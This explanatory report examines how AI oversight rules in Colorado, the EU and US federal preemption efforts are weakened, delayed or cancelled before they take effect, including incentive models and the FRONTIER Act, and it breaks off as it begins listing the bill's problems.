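# Efforts to Weaken, Delay or Cancel AI Oversight Before It Takes Effect

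## What does it mean to remove AI oversight before it takes effect?

Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on artificial intelligence in 2024 and voted to replace it in May 2026, weeks before companies had to obey it. No court had ruled on the law. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster (2026) told clients that the 2024 version will never take effect.

A gap between a rule's adoption and the date it takes effect is normal, because companies need time to prepare and regulators need time to write the details that a statute leaves open. The gap also gives opponents, and supporters who have come to think the rule is badly drafted, a chance to change it before anyone has seen how it works in practice.

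An *oversight mechanism* is a law, agency power, reporting duty, audit, standard or published company commitment that lets someone other than an AI system's developers check or restrain the system. Its *application date* is the first day people must comply with it. The *pre-application period* runs from the mechanism's first formal proposal to that date. Removing oversight before it takes effect means using this period to eliminate, delay or narrow the mechanism, or to ensure that nobody will enforce it.

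This report does not cover non-compliance, where a company breaks a rule after it starts to apply, or inaction, where no legislator or agency ever proposes a rule. It also excludes AI systems that tamper with their own monitoring, because its subject is the actions of governments, companies and campaigners.

### The life of a rule

A rule starts as a proposal, usually a bill in a legislature or, in the European Union, a draft from the European Commission, the Union's executive. The simplest way to stop a rule at this stage is to withdraw the proposal. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, withdrew a bill that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He plans to reintroduce it in the next session, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.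 A committee can also decline to vote on a proposal, or amend it until little of the original text remains.

Adoption is the final vote. In an American state, the adopted bill then goes to the governor, who can veto it. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Lamont signed it.

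An adopted law then enters into force. Americans often use "effective date" to mean the day on which a law's duties begin. In the EU, however, entry into force often only starts a transition period, and regulators can enforce a duty from its later application date, a distinction that Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains for companies. Under the original wording of Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, the Union's main law on AI, the Act entered into force twenty days after publication and applied in general from 2 August 2026. Its first two chapters, which contain the outright bans, applied from February 2025, and the chapter on general-purpose models applied from August 2025. One group of duties for high-risk systems was to apply from August 2027. Because one law can have several application dates, opponents can target one of them without challenging the rest.

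A legislature can amend or repeal a rule until it takes effect, even in the final days. The EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before many of the high-risk duties were to apply. Legislatures can also act very quickly. Colorado's replacement bill reached the state Senate on 1 May 2026, passed there 34 to 1 on 7 May and passed the House 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

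Many statutes cannot work until an agency has written *implementing rules*, which turn a general duty into instructions. Colorado's attorney general must adopt such rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. He proposed a first draft on 11 August 2026, issued a revised one on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). An agency can hold up a law by not finishing its rules. Companies can also ask the agency for more time, often with reasonable arguments. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objects that final rules would appear only shortly before companies had to follow them. It asks that the obligations begin no earlier than twelve months after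 the final rules are published. But under that arrangement, anyone who can slow the rules down can also delay the start of the duties.

Technical standards raise the same difficulty in Europe. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard written by European standards bodies, and regulators presume that a product which meets it complies with the law behind it. Without the standard, a company has to work out for itself what the law demands. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of standards or equivalent guidance. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that once the Commission confirmed this support was available, the duties would apply after six months for stand-alone uses such as hiring software and after twelve months for AI in regulated products. The proposal also set backstop dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August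 2028, when the duties would begin whether or not the standards existed. Such backstops answer the objection to the Chamber's request, because late standards or guidance can then delay a rule only until a known date.

As the application date approaches, companies may ask a court to block a rule. A *preliminary injunction* suspends a rule while a lawsuit proceeds, and a *temporary restraining order* is a shorter, emergency version. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal judge for both against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people. The ban was due to apply from 1 August. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) denied the temporary restraining order on 31 July and set a hearing on the injunction for 19 August. xAI had filed only three days before the start date, nearly three months after the bill became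 law, and the judge took the wait as a sign that the harm was not immediate.

The last stage is when enforcement begins. A rule can reach its application date intact and still restrain nobody if the agency in charge has no staff or chooses not to act. Colorado's attorney general has told businesses that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Crenshaw found this too vague to plan around, since a policy statement does not bind the attorney general later.

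A court can also delay enforcement, sometimes with the regulator's consent. FindLaw's *Stipulation* defines a stipulation as an agreement between the parties about some aspect of a case. A *stipulated order* is a court order that both sides agreed to, and it does not decide who is right. Colorado's attorney general and xAI obtained one on 27 April 2026. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), the attorney general may not even open an investigation into violations of the AI law, or of its replacement, that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's upcoming request for an injunction. The duties still begin on 1 January 2027, but Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) points out that the court's schedule may determine when the attorney general can start to enforce them.

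A company's published safety commitment doesn't last nearly as long as a statute, because the company can usually withdraw it without anyone else's approval.

### Overriding state law from Washington

Federal law can also override American state laws at any of these stages, which is called *preemption*. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into two types. It is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied when a court infers this from the structure and purpose of the federal law, for instance because nobody could obey both laws at once. Congress can limit preemption with a *savings clause*, which protects named kinds of state law.

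How much state law survives depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. *Floor preemption* displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, states may set stricter pollution standards than the federal government but not laxer ones, as ChangeLab Solutions explains. A ceiling forbids stricter state laws. In *Asymmetrical Regulation*, the legal scholar William Buzbee (2007) argued that floors and ceilings affect institutions in fundamentally different ways, even though they look like mirror images. In AI policy, a state that thinks Congress has missed a danger can still legislate against it under a floor, but under a ceiling it must wait for Congress to act again. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed turning the preemption clause of the FRONTIER Act, her pending bill on the most capable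 AI models, into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service notes that supporters of broad preemption usually cite the value of one national rule and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can try different policies and are closer to their voters. Both arguments have force for AI. A company that sells one product in fifty states would prefer not to comply with a different definition of it in each. At the panel where Fiefia spoke, Matt Schruers, the trade association's head, warned that the cost of differing rules falls hardest on small firms. But a single rule helps the public only if it is in place and has a practical effect.

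That condition matters most for a *moratorium*, a fixed-term ban on making or enforcing a kind of law. A moratorium on state AI laws is a form of preemption, but it need not replace the state duties it blocks with federal ones. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) recounts how some Republican legislators tried to pass one in 2025 by attaching it to a *must-pass bill*. Legislators cannot easily let such a bill fail, because it covers something like the budget or defence, so an unrelated clause inside it may become law without winning a majority of its own. The method can still fail, as it did on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium from that year's budget bill.

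### Four outcomes

Whatever the instrument, an attempt that succeeds ends in one or more of four ways. The examples here are invented.

- *Cancelled*: the rule is gone. A state repeals its chatbot-labelling law in March, three months before the labels were to appear.
- *Postponed*: the date moves. A parliament shifts the start of a duty to report AI accidents from 2027 to 2029.
- *Narrowed*: the duties or the scope shrink. An amendment limits a testing law for hiring software to employers with more than 5,000 staff.
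- *Unenforced*: the rule stands but nobody applies it. Developers must file safety plans from January, and the office that should read them has no employees.

The outcomes can overlap. Colorado cancelled its 2024 statute and replaced it with a narrower one that has a later date. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and narrowed a duty on staff training. Companies previously had to *ensure* that the people who run their AI systems understood them well enough. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now have to take measures that *support* such understanding. The Omnibus also tightened the AI Act by adding a ban on nudification tools.

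*Regulatory capture* describes a motive, which none of the four words does. It means that an industry has steered its own regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. A postponement alone does not establish capture. Someone who alleges it has to show that the industry caused the change and that the change left the public worse off.

### Telling a repair from a weakening

Supporters of a change to a rule nearly always call it a repair, while opponents call it a weakening. James Coleman, a sponsor of Colorado's rewrite, called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Both statements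 can be true, so it helps to compare the original and rewritten texts before debating motives.

Five questions are enough for most cases: who the rule covers, what they must do, when it takes effect, who checks compliance, and what the penalty is for a breach. Suppose a state passes a law on audits of AI models, and the legislature postpones it by a year before it takes effect.

| Question | Before the change | After the change |
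|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What must they do? | Hire an independent auditor every year and publish the findings | The same |
| From when? | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who checks? | The state attorney general | The same |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to $1 million for each missed audit | The same |

Only the date has changed, so the amendment only postpones the law. The public loses one round of audits, and a model that its developer released in February 2027 and retired that December would never be audited. If the amendment had also raised the revenue threshold to $5 billion, the first row would have changed too, and the law would have been both postponed and narrowed.

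Whether the one-year delay is a repair depends on whether anyone could have complied by the original date, which the table does not show. If the state had licensed no auditors by the end of 2026, the original date would have produced fines and no audits, so the public loses very little from the delay. If ten licensed firms were ready, the public loses a year of audits for no benefit. A lack of auditors also becomes a less convincing reason if the legislature uses it again in 2027 to seek another year.

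The bottom two rows deserve as much attention as the top ones, because a change there can weaken a law without touching its main duties. For example, lawmakers might add a *cure period*, during which a company can fix a violation before the authority can sue. This is sensible for an honest mistake in a form, but it also lets a company that skipped an audit on purpose avoid a penalty for its first offence. Changes in the top rows can look more serious than they are. An exemption for spell-checkers, for instance, narrows a law on hiring software but takes nothing from job applicants.

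## Why fight a rule before it applies?

Companies can oppose a rule at any time, but their best chance is often in the months before it applies. By then they can estimate what it will cost them, while the people it would help may not know it exists and have not yet used it.

### Few payers, many beneficiaries

Suppose a law makes five AI developers hire auditors, at a cost of $10 million a year each, and the audits prevent $100 million a year of harm to 50 million people. The law prevents twice as much harm as it costs. But if it were cancelled, each developer would save $10 million a year, while each of those 50 million people would lose an average of $2 a year. A developer can pay for lobbyists and still save money, but almost nobody will spend an evening reading a bill to protect $2 a year.

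Economists say such a law has *concentrated costs and diffuse benefits*. Even someone who knows about the $2 has a reason not to campaign for the law, because it will protect everybody either way. This is the *free-rider problem*, a central subject of Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Five companies face the same problem, but each can notice when another fails to pay its share.

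The economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry with a lot at stake will work to replace a legislator who refuses it. But if a policy costs each voter only a little, learning about it is not worth their time. An essay in ProMarket (2021) calls consumers in this position "rationally ignorant" and adds that people who don't know what to ask for cannot be politically effective.

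Stigler wrote mostly about industries that wanted regulation because it could protect them from competitors. Texas and Louisiana, for example, let trucks carry up to 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. His theory also covers resistance to regulation. He wrote that if the people a measure would hurt can organise, they will "weaken, delay, or prevent the legislation".

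Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. The number of trucks on farms, the length of rail journeys and the quality of roads together accounted for about half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks. But in his study of occupational licensing, more than half of the estimates were not statistically significant. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Sam Peltzman, his student and later colleague, concluded fifty years later that the article's influence came more from its question than from its answer.

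Peltzman had earlier turned the theory into a formal model. In Peltzman (1976), *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, a politician chooses whom to favour so as to maximise a majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who gain from the policy. The net probability that a gainer supports the politician is f, and the net probability that a loser opposes the politician is h. Both probabilities depend on how much each person stands to gain or lose.

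If 10,000 of a million voters gain a lot from a policy, and half of them vote for the politician behind it as a result, the policy brings in 5,000 votes. If one in 500 of the remaining voters, who all lose from the policy, cares enough to vote against the politician, it loses 1,980. If publicity raises that share to one in 100, the policy loses 9,900 votes and the politician should drop it. A handful of AI companies control few votes, so they mainly contribute money, which gainers in the model spend on reducing the share of losers who vote against the politician. Postponing a rule probably keeps that share low as well, because the losers are giving up a benefit they never had.

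Peltzman also corrected Stigler, arguing that a politician will add to an industry's favours only until the next one would lose as much support as it gains, so no single interest gets everything it wants. This suggests that companies that want a repeal will often have to settle for a later start date or a narrower duty.

### A rule without defenders

Once a rule takes effect, it can gain new supporters. Political scientists call this *policy feedback*. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) gives the example of pensions for American Civil War veterans. The veterans organised to demand better pensions after legislators had made them more generous, so the policy helped to create the pressure group.

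Before an AI law applies, it has no group of existing beneficiaries to defend it. If the law gives job applicants the right to challenge a rejection by hiring software, no applicant can yet tell a legislative committee about winning a challenge. The auditors who would earn their living from the law have few clients, and the agency that will enforce it may not have hired anyone yet.

Even a popular policy can be vulnerable to opposition if the agency responsible for it is weak. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), compare two federal agencies that worked against racial discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission successfully challenged discrimination at work. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had support from the courts and advocacy groups, but it was less independent, and a political backlash stopped it from attacking segregated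 housing.

Reforms for the general public are especially hard to sustain. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, says they are also among the most difficult to achieve, because they often lack the backing of powerful groups. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, ordinary citizens may lose interest after the vote, just as the industry gathers resources for the next fight over the reform.

A long wait for benefits makes this worse. The US government began collecting the Social Security payroll tax in 1937, but under the original law it would have paid no retirement benefits until 1942. Workers were paying for a programme that had not helped anyone, and it was losing popularity to rival old-age assistance that paid out immediately. Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, was running within a year of its adoption in 1965, so its beneficiaries soon had a reason to defend it.

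People with no experience of a law also have to rely on what others tell them about it. In 1988, Congress voted by a large majority to expand Medicare, with an extra premium of up to $800 for the richest beneficiaries. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer people, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

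Opponents can organise sooner because they can see in the text what the rule would cost them. Pierson cites David Vogel's finding that American regulatory laws of the early 1970s, which covered many industries at once, led businesses to form or revive common lobbying organisations. A broad AI law might have the same effect by giving banks, hospitals and software companies a shared reason to object.

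Government spending programmes are less likely to be changed or terminated after they have survived for about a decade, according to research Patashnik describes in the Niskanen Center's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive*. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 1 percent chance of termination and a 4 to 5 percent chance of some change or termination. These figures may not carry over to AI rules, because spending programmes send people money.

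Some reforms with diffuse benefits do last. Patashnik and Zelizer point to the Clean Air Act and airline deregulation. Deregulation lasted partly because Congress abolished the board that had shielded airlines from competition. Pierson himself warned that the evidence for policy feedback was mostly persuasive examples, and that nobody knew how common the effect was.

### What a delay is worth to a company

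A simple formula shows why a company might spend heavily on a delay even if it expects the rule to apply eventually:

V = C·T + p·s·C·(H − T)

V is the value of the delay to the company, and C is the yearly cost of compliance. T is the length of the delay and H is the number of years the company plans for, both counted from the original application date. p is the chance that the delay leads to a lasting cut in the rule, and s is the share of the cost that such a cut would save.

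The first term, C·T, is the money saved while the rule is on hold. The second is the expected saving afterwards. A delay gives opponents time to elect new legislators, persuade current ones to reconsider, or find allies, and any of these could permanently reduce what the rule costs them.

Suppose a company would spend $10 million a year (C) on compliance over ten years (H), and a 16-month delay (T) brings a 30 percent chance (p) of a lasting cut that halves this cost (s = 0.5). These numbers are illustrative, although the European Union did postpone its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. The company saves $13.3 million during the delay. Compliance would cost $86.7 million over the remaining 8⅔ years, and a 30 percent chance of saving half of that is worth another $13 million. The delay is therefore worth about $26 million, and about half of this comes from the chance of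 a lasting cut.

| Assumption | Saved during the delay | Expected saving afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $13.3 million | $13.0 million | $26.3 million |
| No chance of a lasting cut (p = 0) | $13.3 million | $0 | $13.3 million |
| A small chance of a lasting cut (p = 0.07) | $13.3 million | $3.0 million | $16.4 million |
| A twenty-year horizon (H = 20) | $13.3 million | $28.0 million | $41.3 million |

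The third row's chance of change is roughly what Patashnik's upper figure of 5 percent a year implies over 16 months. The last row matters because policies can last a long time. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How long do policy changes matter* estimates that a policy's half-life is about 50 years. If a cut lasts that long, a ten-year horizon understates its value.

In these totals, a dollar saved in year nine counts as much as a dollar saved today. If the company discounts future savings at 8 percent a year, the $26 million falls to about $21 million. The campaign might also fail, but even with a one-in-five chance of winning the delay, the company could justify spending up to about $4 million on the campaign.

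A delay is worth less to a company that has already complied. Suppose the company has built its record-keeping system and trained its staff, and cannot recover what it spent. Running the system costs $2 million a year, so the same delay would save it about $5 million. It would still prefer the delay, but has less reason to fight for it.

The company's preference reverses if the rule also brings it business, perhaps because customers leave rivals that have not complied. If that business is worth $3 million a year, the company gains a net $1 million a year from the rule. The delay then costs it about $2.6 million, assuming that a lasting cut would halve both its costs and its advantage. Patashnik argues more generally that policies tend to last longer when businesses have made hard-to-reverse investments in them.

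But support from companies that complied early doesn't prove that the rule is good for the public. The railways in Stigler's account had commercial reasons to favour strict limits on trucks.

### The case for changing a rule early

The incentives described so far would exist even if every rule were well designed, but many are not. Legislators who regulate a new technology have to guess how people will use it and which safeguards will work. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) warns that detailed requirements can freeze early assumptions into law.

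They connect this problem to *Collingridge's dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so established that changing it is expensive.

The things that protect a good rule after its application date would also protect a bad one. Pierson borrows an example from economic historians, who argue that the QWERTY keyboard survived because it was well established when more efficient layouts appeared. A badly designed audit requirement could survive in the same way once companies have bought software for it and auditors have trained in it, and the companies that profit from it would then lobby to keep it.

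Legislators can correct a mistake in a rule much more cheaply before it applies. If 200 companies must each spend $2 million on a reporting system, and the legislature already knows it chose the wrong format, letting the rule apply and fixing it a year later would waste $400 million. The companies that complain may also be the best informed, because they discover which of the required tests exist when they try to buy them.

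An early change can also strengthen a rule. In 1939, Congress moved the first Social Security retirement benefits forward from 1942 to 1940, raised the payments and extended the programme to surviving dependants. The programme might not have lasted if Congress had refused to change the original law.

This argument justifies a correction more easily than a delay. Nobody has to follow a postponed rule, so the delay produces no evidence about how well it works. The extra months are useful if an agency is finishing its guidance or engineers are testing a standard. Otherwise, companies and their customers keep building products and habits around the technology, which is the entrenchment Collingridge worried about.

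### What a later rule cannot undo

Some developments in AI may be much harder to reverse than a habit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an August paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development even if they wanted to. Barnett imagines an international agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI models and keeps most AI chips in monitored data centres. He then lists fifteen ways governments could lose this option, rating five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

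Barnett cites estimates that better training methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of between 4 and about 235 during a 16-month delay. If a law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, a model as capable as those its drafters had in mind could fall below the threshold before the law applies.

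If a developer publishes a dangerous model while a rule is on hold, a later rule may punish the developer but cannot recall the copies. The *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training, take up about one terabyte for the largest open models, so anyone with an ordinary hard drive can copy them. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Barnett adds that nobody can reliably verify that a developer has deleted every copy of even an unreleased model.

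His argument applies to some delayed rules much more than others. Delaying a law on hiring software by a year may harm job applicants, but it has little to do with the fifteen developments on his list. Delaying reporting duties for frontier developers is closer to his concern. He wants governments to require reports on AI capabilities and incidents and to protect employees who disclose problems, because officials could otherwise not know that a dangerous model exists.

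Barnett accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could reply that the same ignorance makes early rules more likely to be wrong. He answers that the measures he proposes would cost relatively little now and leave the decision about stronger restrictions for later, although he doesn't estimate the cost.

He places the influence of AI companies among the four reversible developments. He expects the companies to grow richer and lobby against restraint, which could increase public support for continued development and make governments less willing to accept international inspections. But their influence can decline, and a legislature that postpones a rule under pressure one year can reverse that vote the next. If a developer releases a dangerous model before then, the new vote will be too late to contain it.

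## Can the US federal government cancel state AI laws in advance?

Congress can override state AI laws, including laws not yet written. The president cannot do this alone, although he can discourage states from passing or enforcing them. Starting in May 2025, Republican leaders tried several ways to override state laws, and some Democrats joined the later attempts. Congress had not passed any of these measures by early December 2026.

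### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause had exceptions, such as for laws that remove obstacles to AI. Existing state AI laws would have remained law but gone unenforced, as would most new ones, and the clause did not replace them with federal requirements.

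Republicans chose the budget bill because it could pass the Senate with fewer votes. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, while a budget bill that goes through a process called *reconciliation* needs only a simple majority. But the Senate's *Byrd rule* lets any senator object to a clause in such a bill if it has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or only an incidental one. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test.

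Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition of federal funding. His version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for high-speed internet. A state that accepted any of this money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. This is legally weaker than a ban because a state can refuse the money. Opponents feared that the wording also put at risk the $42 billion that Congress had already given the programme, which would have made refusal far more expensive.

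Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that spared laws on child safety and on people's likenesses, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. Critics said this condition would let companies challenge nearly every law the compromise was meant to spare. Blackburn then withdrew her support on the Senate floor, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

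The Senate then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. But the vote shows that senators would not risk a large budget bill for this clause.

### The defence bill

President Trump revived the idea in November 2025, when he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders considered using the annual defence bill to pass it. The Byrd rule does not apply to that bill, so it could have included an outright ban with no link to spending. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which means support from both parties.

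Republican leaders gave up on using the defense bill to block state AI laws in December 2025. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans had pushed for a compromise that would let states keep passing laws to protect children or prevent fraud. The same kinds of laws had divided the party that summer.

Jung supports federal preemption of state AI laws and works at TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation. He concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. A party can avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold by using a budget bill, but the policy must then comply with a rule that limits such bills to provisions affecting spending or revenue.

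### What an executive order can do

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies four main ways to put pressure on states:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states on it lose access to part of their remaining broadband money.
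- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when its own statute overrides state AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.

None of these steps voids a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials, and it can override state law only by using a power that the Constitution or Congress has given him. No federal AI statute gives him such a power. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote in December 2025 that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast. The order seems to reflect this limit, since it directs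 officials to work with Congress on a national standard and to act "consistent with applicable law".

The task force therefore has to persuade a judge. One argument in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate business in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California keep a ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. A state AI law would be more vulnerable if it discriminated against out-of-state companies.

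Another ground is that existing federal law displaces the state law. The FTC's part in the order depends on this argument. The FTC Act forbids companies from deceiving their customers, and some state laws supposedly require developers to alter a model's truthful answers. A developer that obeyed such a state law would therefore be deceiving its customers. Because it could not obey both laws, the federal one would prevail.

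The second step is the weak one. A law against discrimination in hiring software may require a company to change how the software ranks applicants, but that doesn't mean the old ranking was true and the new one is false. A law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan doesn't change the model's answers, so even if courts accepted the theory, it would apply to only some state laws.

The order gave the FTC 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to issue its statement. On 1 July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November. A final version would explain how the FTC reads the statute but would not bind a court.

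The funding conditions may have more effect. States with listed laws would become ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks. Agencies must also consider whether they can attach a similar condition to their other discretionary grants. A state that already has an AI law would then have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts, so state officials would suspend enforcement without a vote in the legislature.

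Courts might strike down such conditions, because an agency can add only the grant terms that Congress allows, and the order itself limits the broadband condition to what federal law permits. But a state may give in before a court rules. Suppose a state expects $200 million in leftover broadband money, and its lawyers see a 25 percent chance of losing it. The expected loss is $50 million, and even if the state wins, it may wait years for the money. The governor will probably face more pressure from counties waiting for broadband than from the people the AI law would protect.

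The order has not stopped states from legislating. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2026, five months after the order, and the Illinois legislature passed a safety bill for frontier developers that spring. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but the state legislature rewrote it before any court ruled on the task force's arguments.

### A bargain over children

The order also directed two White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. In the resulting framework, published on 20 March 2026, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was only a recommendation, but it showed what concessions the administration was willing to make.

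The White House accepted that Congress should let states enforce general child-protection laws, including laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House also recommended age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, and protecting households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, the head of the technology trade group CCIA, said the framework showed the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI. He added that an overly restrictive approach that is not matched to risk "may invite legal challenge".

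By June, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House on a package that would combine preemption with new rules on children's online safety, IAPP reports. Combining them could win over legislators who would vote against preemption alone but don't want to vote against protecting children. It also makes it harder to tell whether Congress would accept preemption on its own. Rules that protect teenagers from chatbots would not replace a requirement to report that a model has helped someone carry out a cyberattack.

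### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to sign on to a preemption bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and in June 2026 they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal duties in return for limits on the states.

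The draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its duties for frontier developers would also have lapsed after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Those duties drew heavily on the California and New York laws on frontier models and on the similar Illinois bill.

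On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported the lawmakers' warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The near-even party split suggests that state legislators were defending their own powers as well as a view about AI.

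Earlier that month, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) had argued that the states would remain involved, and compared the draft to the Clean Air Act. It said state attorneys general could receive developers' non-public reports and help enforce the federal rules, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The comparison is only half right, because the Clean Air Act also lets states set stricter limits on pollution from factories and power stations, and the June draft had no equivalent.

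In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states to adopt or enforce any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. The bill would put federal duties in each of them:

| Area | What states could no longer require | What the bill would require instead |
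|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risks, and of related test results and model capabilities | A published safety framework from large frontier developers, and a report from every frontier developer with each new frontier model |
| Outside checks | Audits, certification or verification related to catastrophic risks | A yearly audit of large frontier developers, and continuous assessment of the very largest by a licensed verifier |
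| Incidents | Reports to any government body of safety or security incidents | Reports of critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department |

A frontier model here is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "catastrophic" risk is a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a listed cause, such as help with a weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

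Under Section 9(c), states could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for the AI that state governments buy. The Utah bill that Doug Fiefia withdrew would have required developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and Section 9(b) would bar both duties. The bill's child-protection plan for chatbots would probably survive under the exception for minors. Its right for whistleblowers to sue would probably survive too, because it falls outside the three areas.

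In some respects the federal duties would be stronger than the state laws they replaced. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating such an order would cost up to $10 million a day. The Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should legislate quickly, because a frontier AI system had recently surprised the government, which improvised a response under legally doubtful powers.

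But the text of the bill leaves at least four problems.

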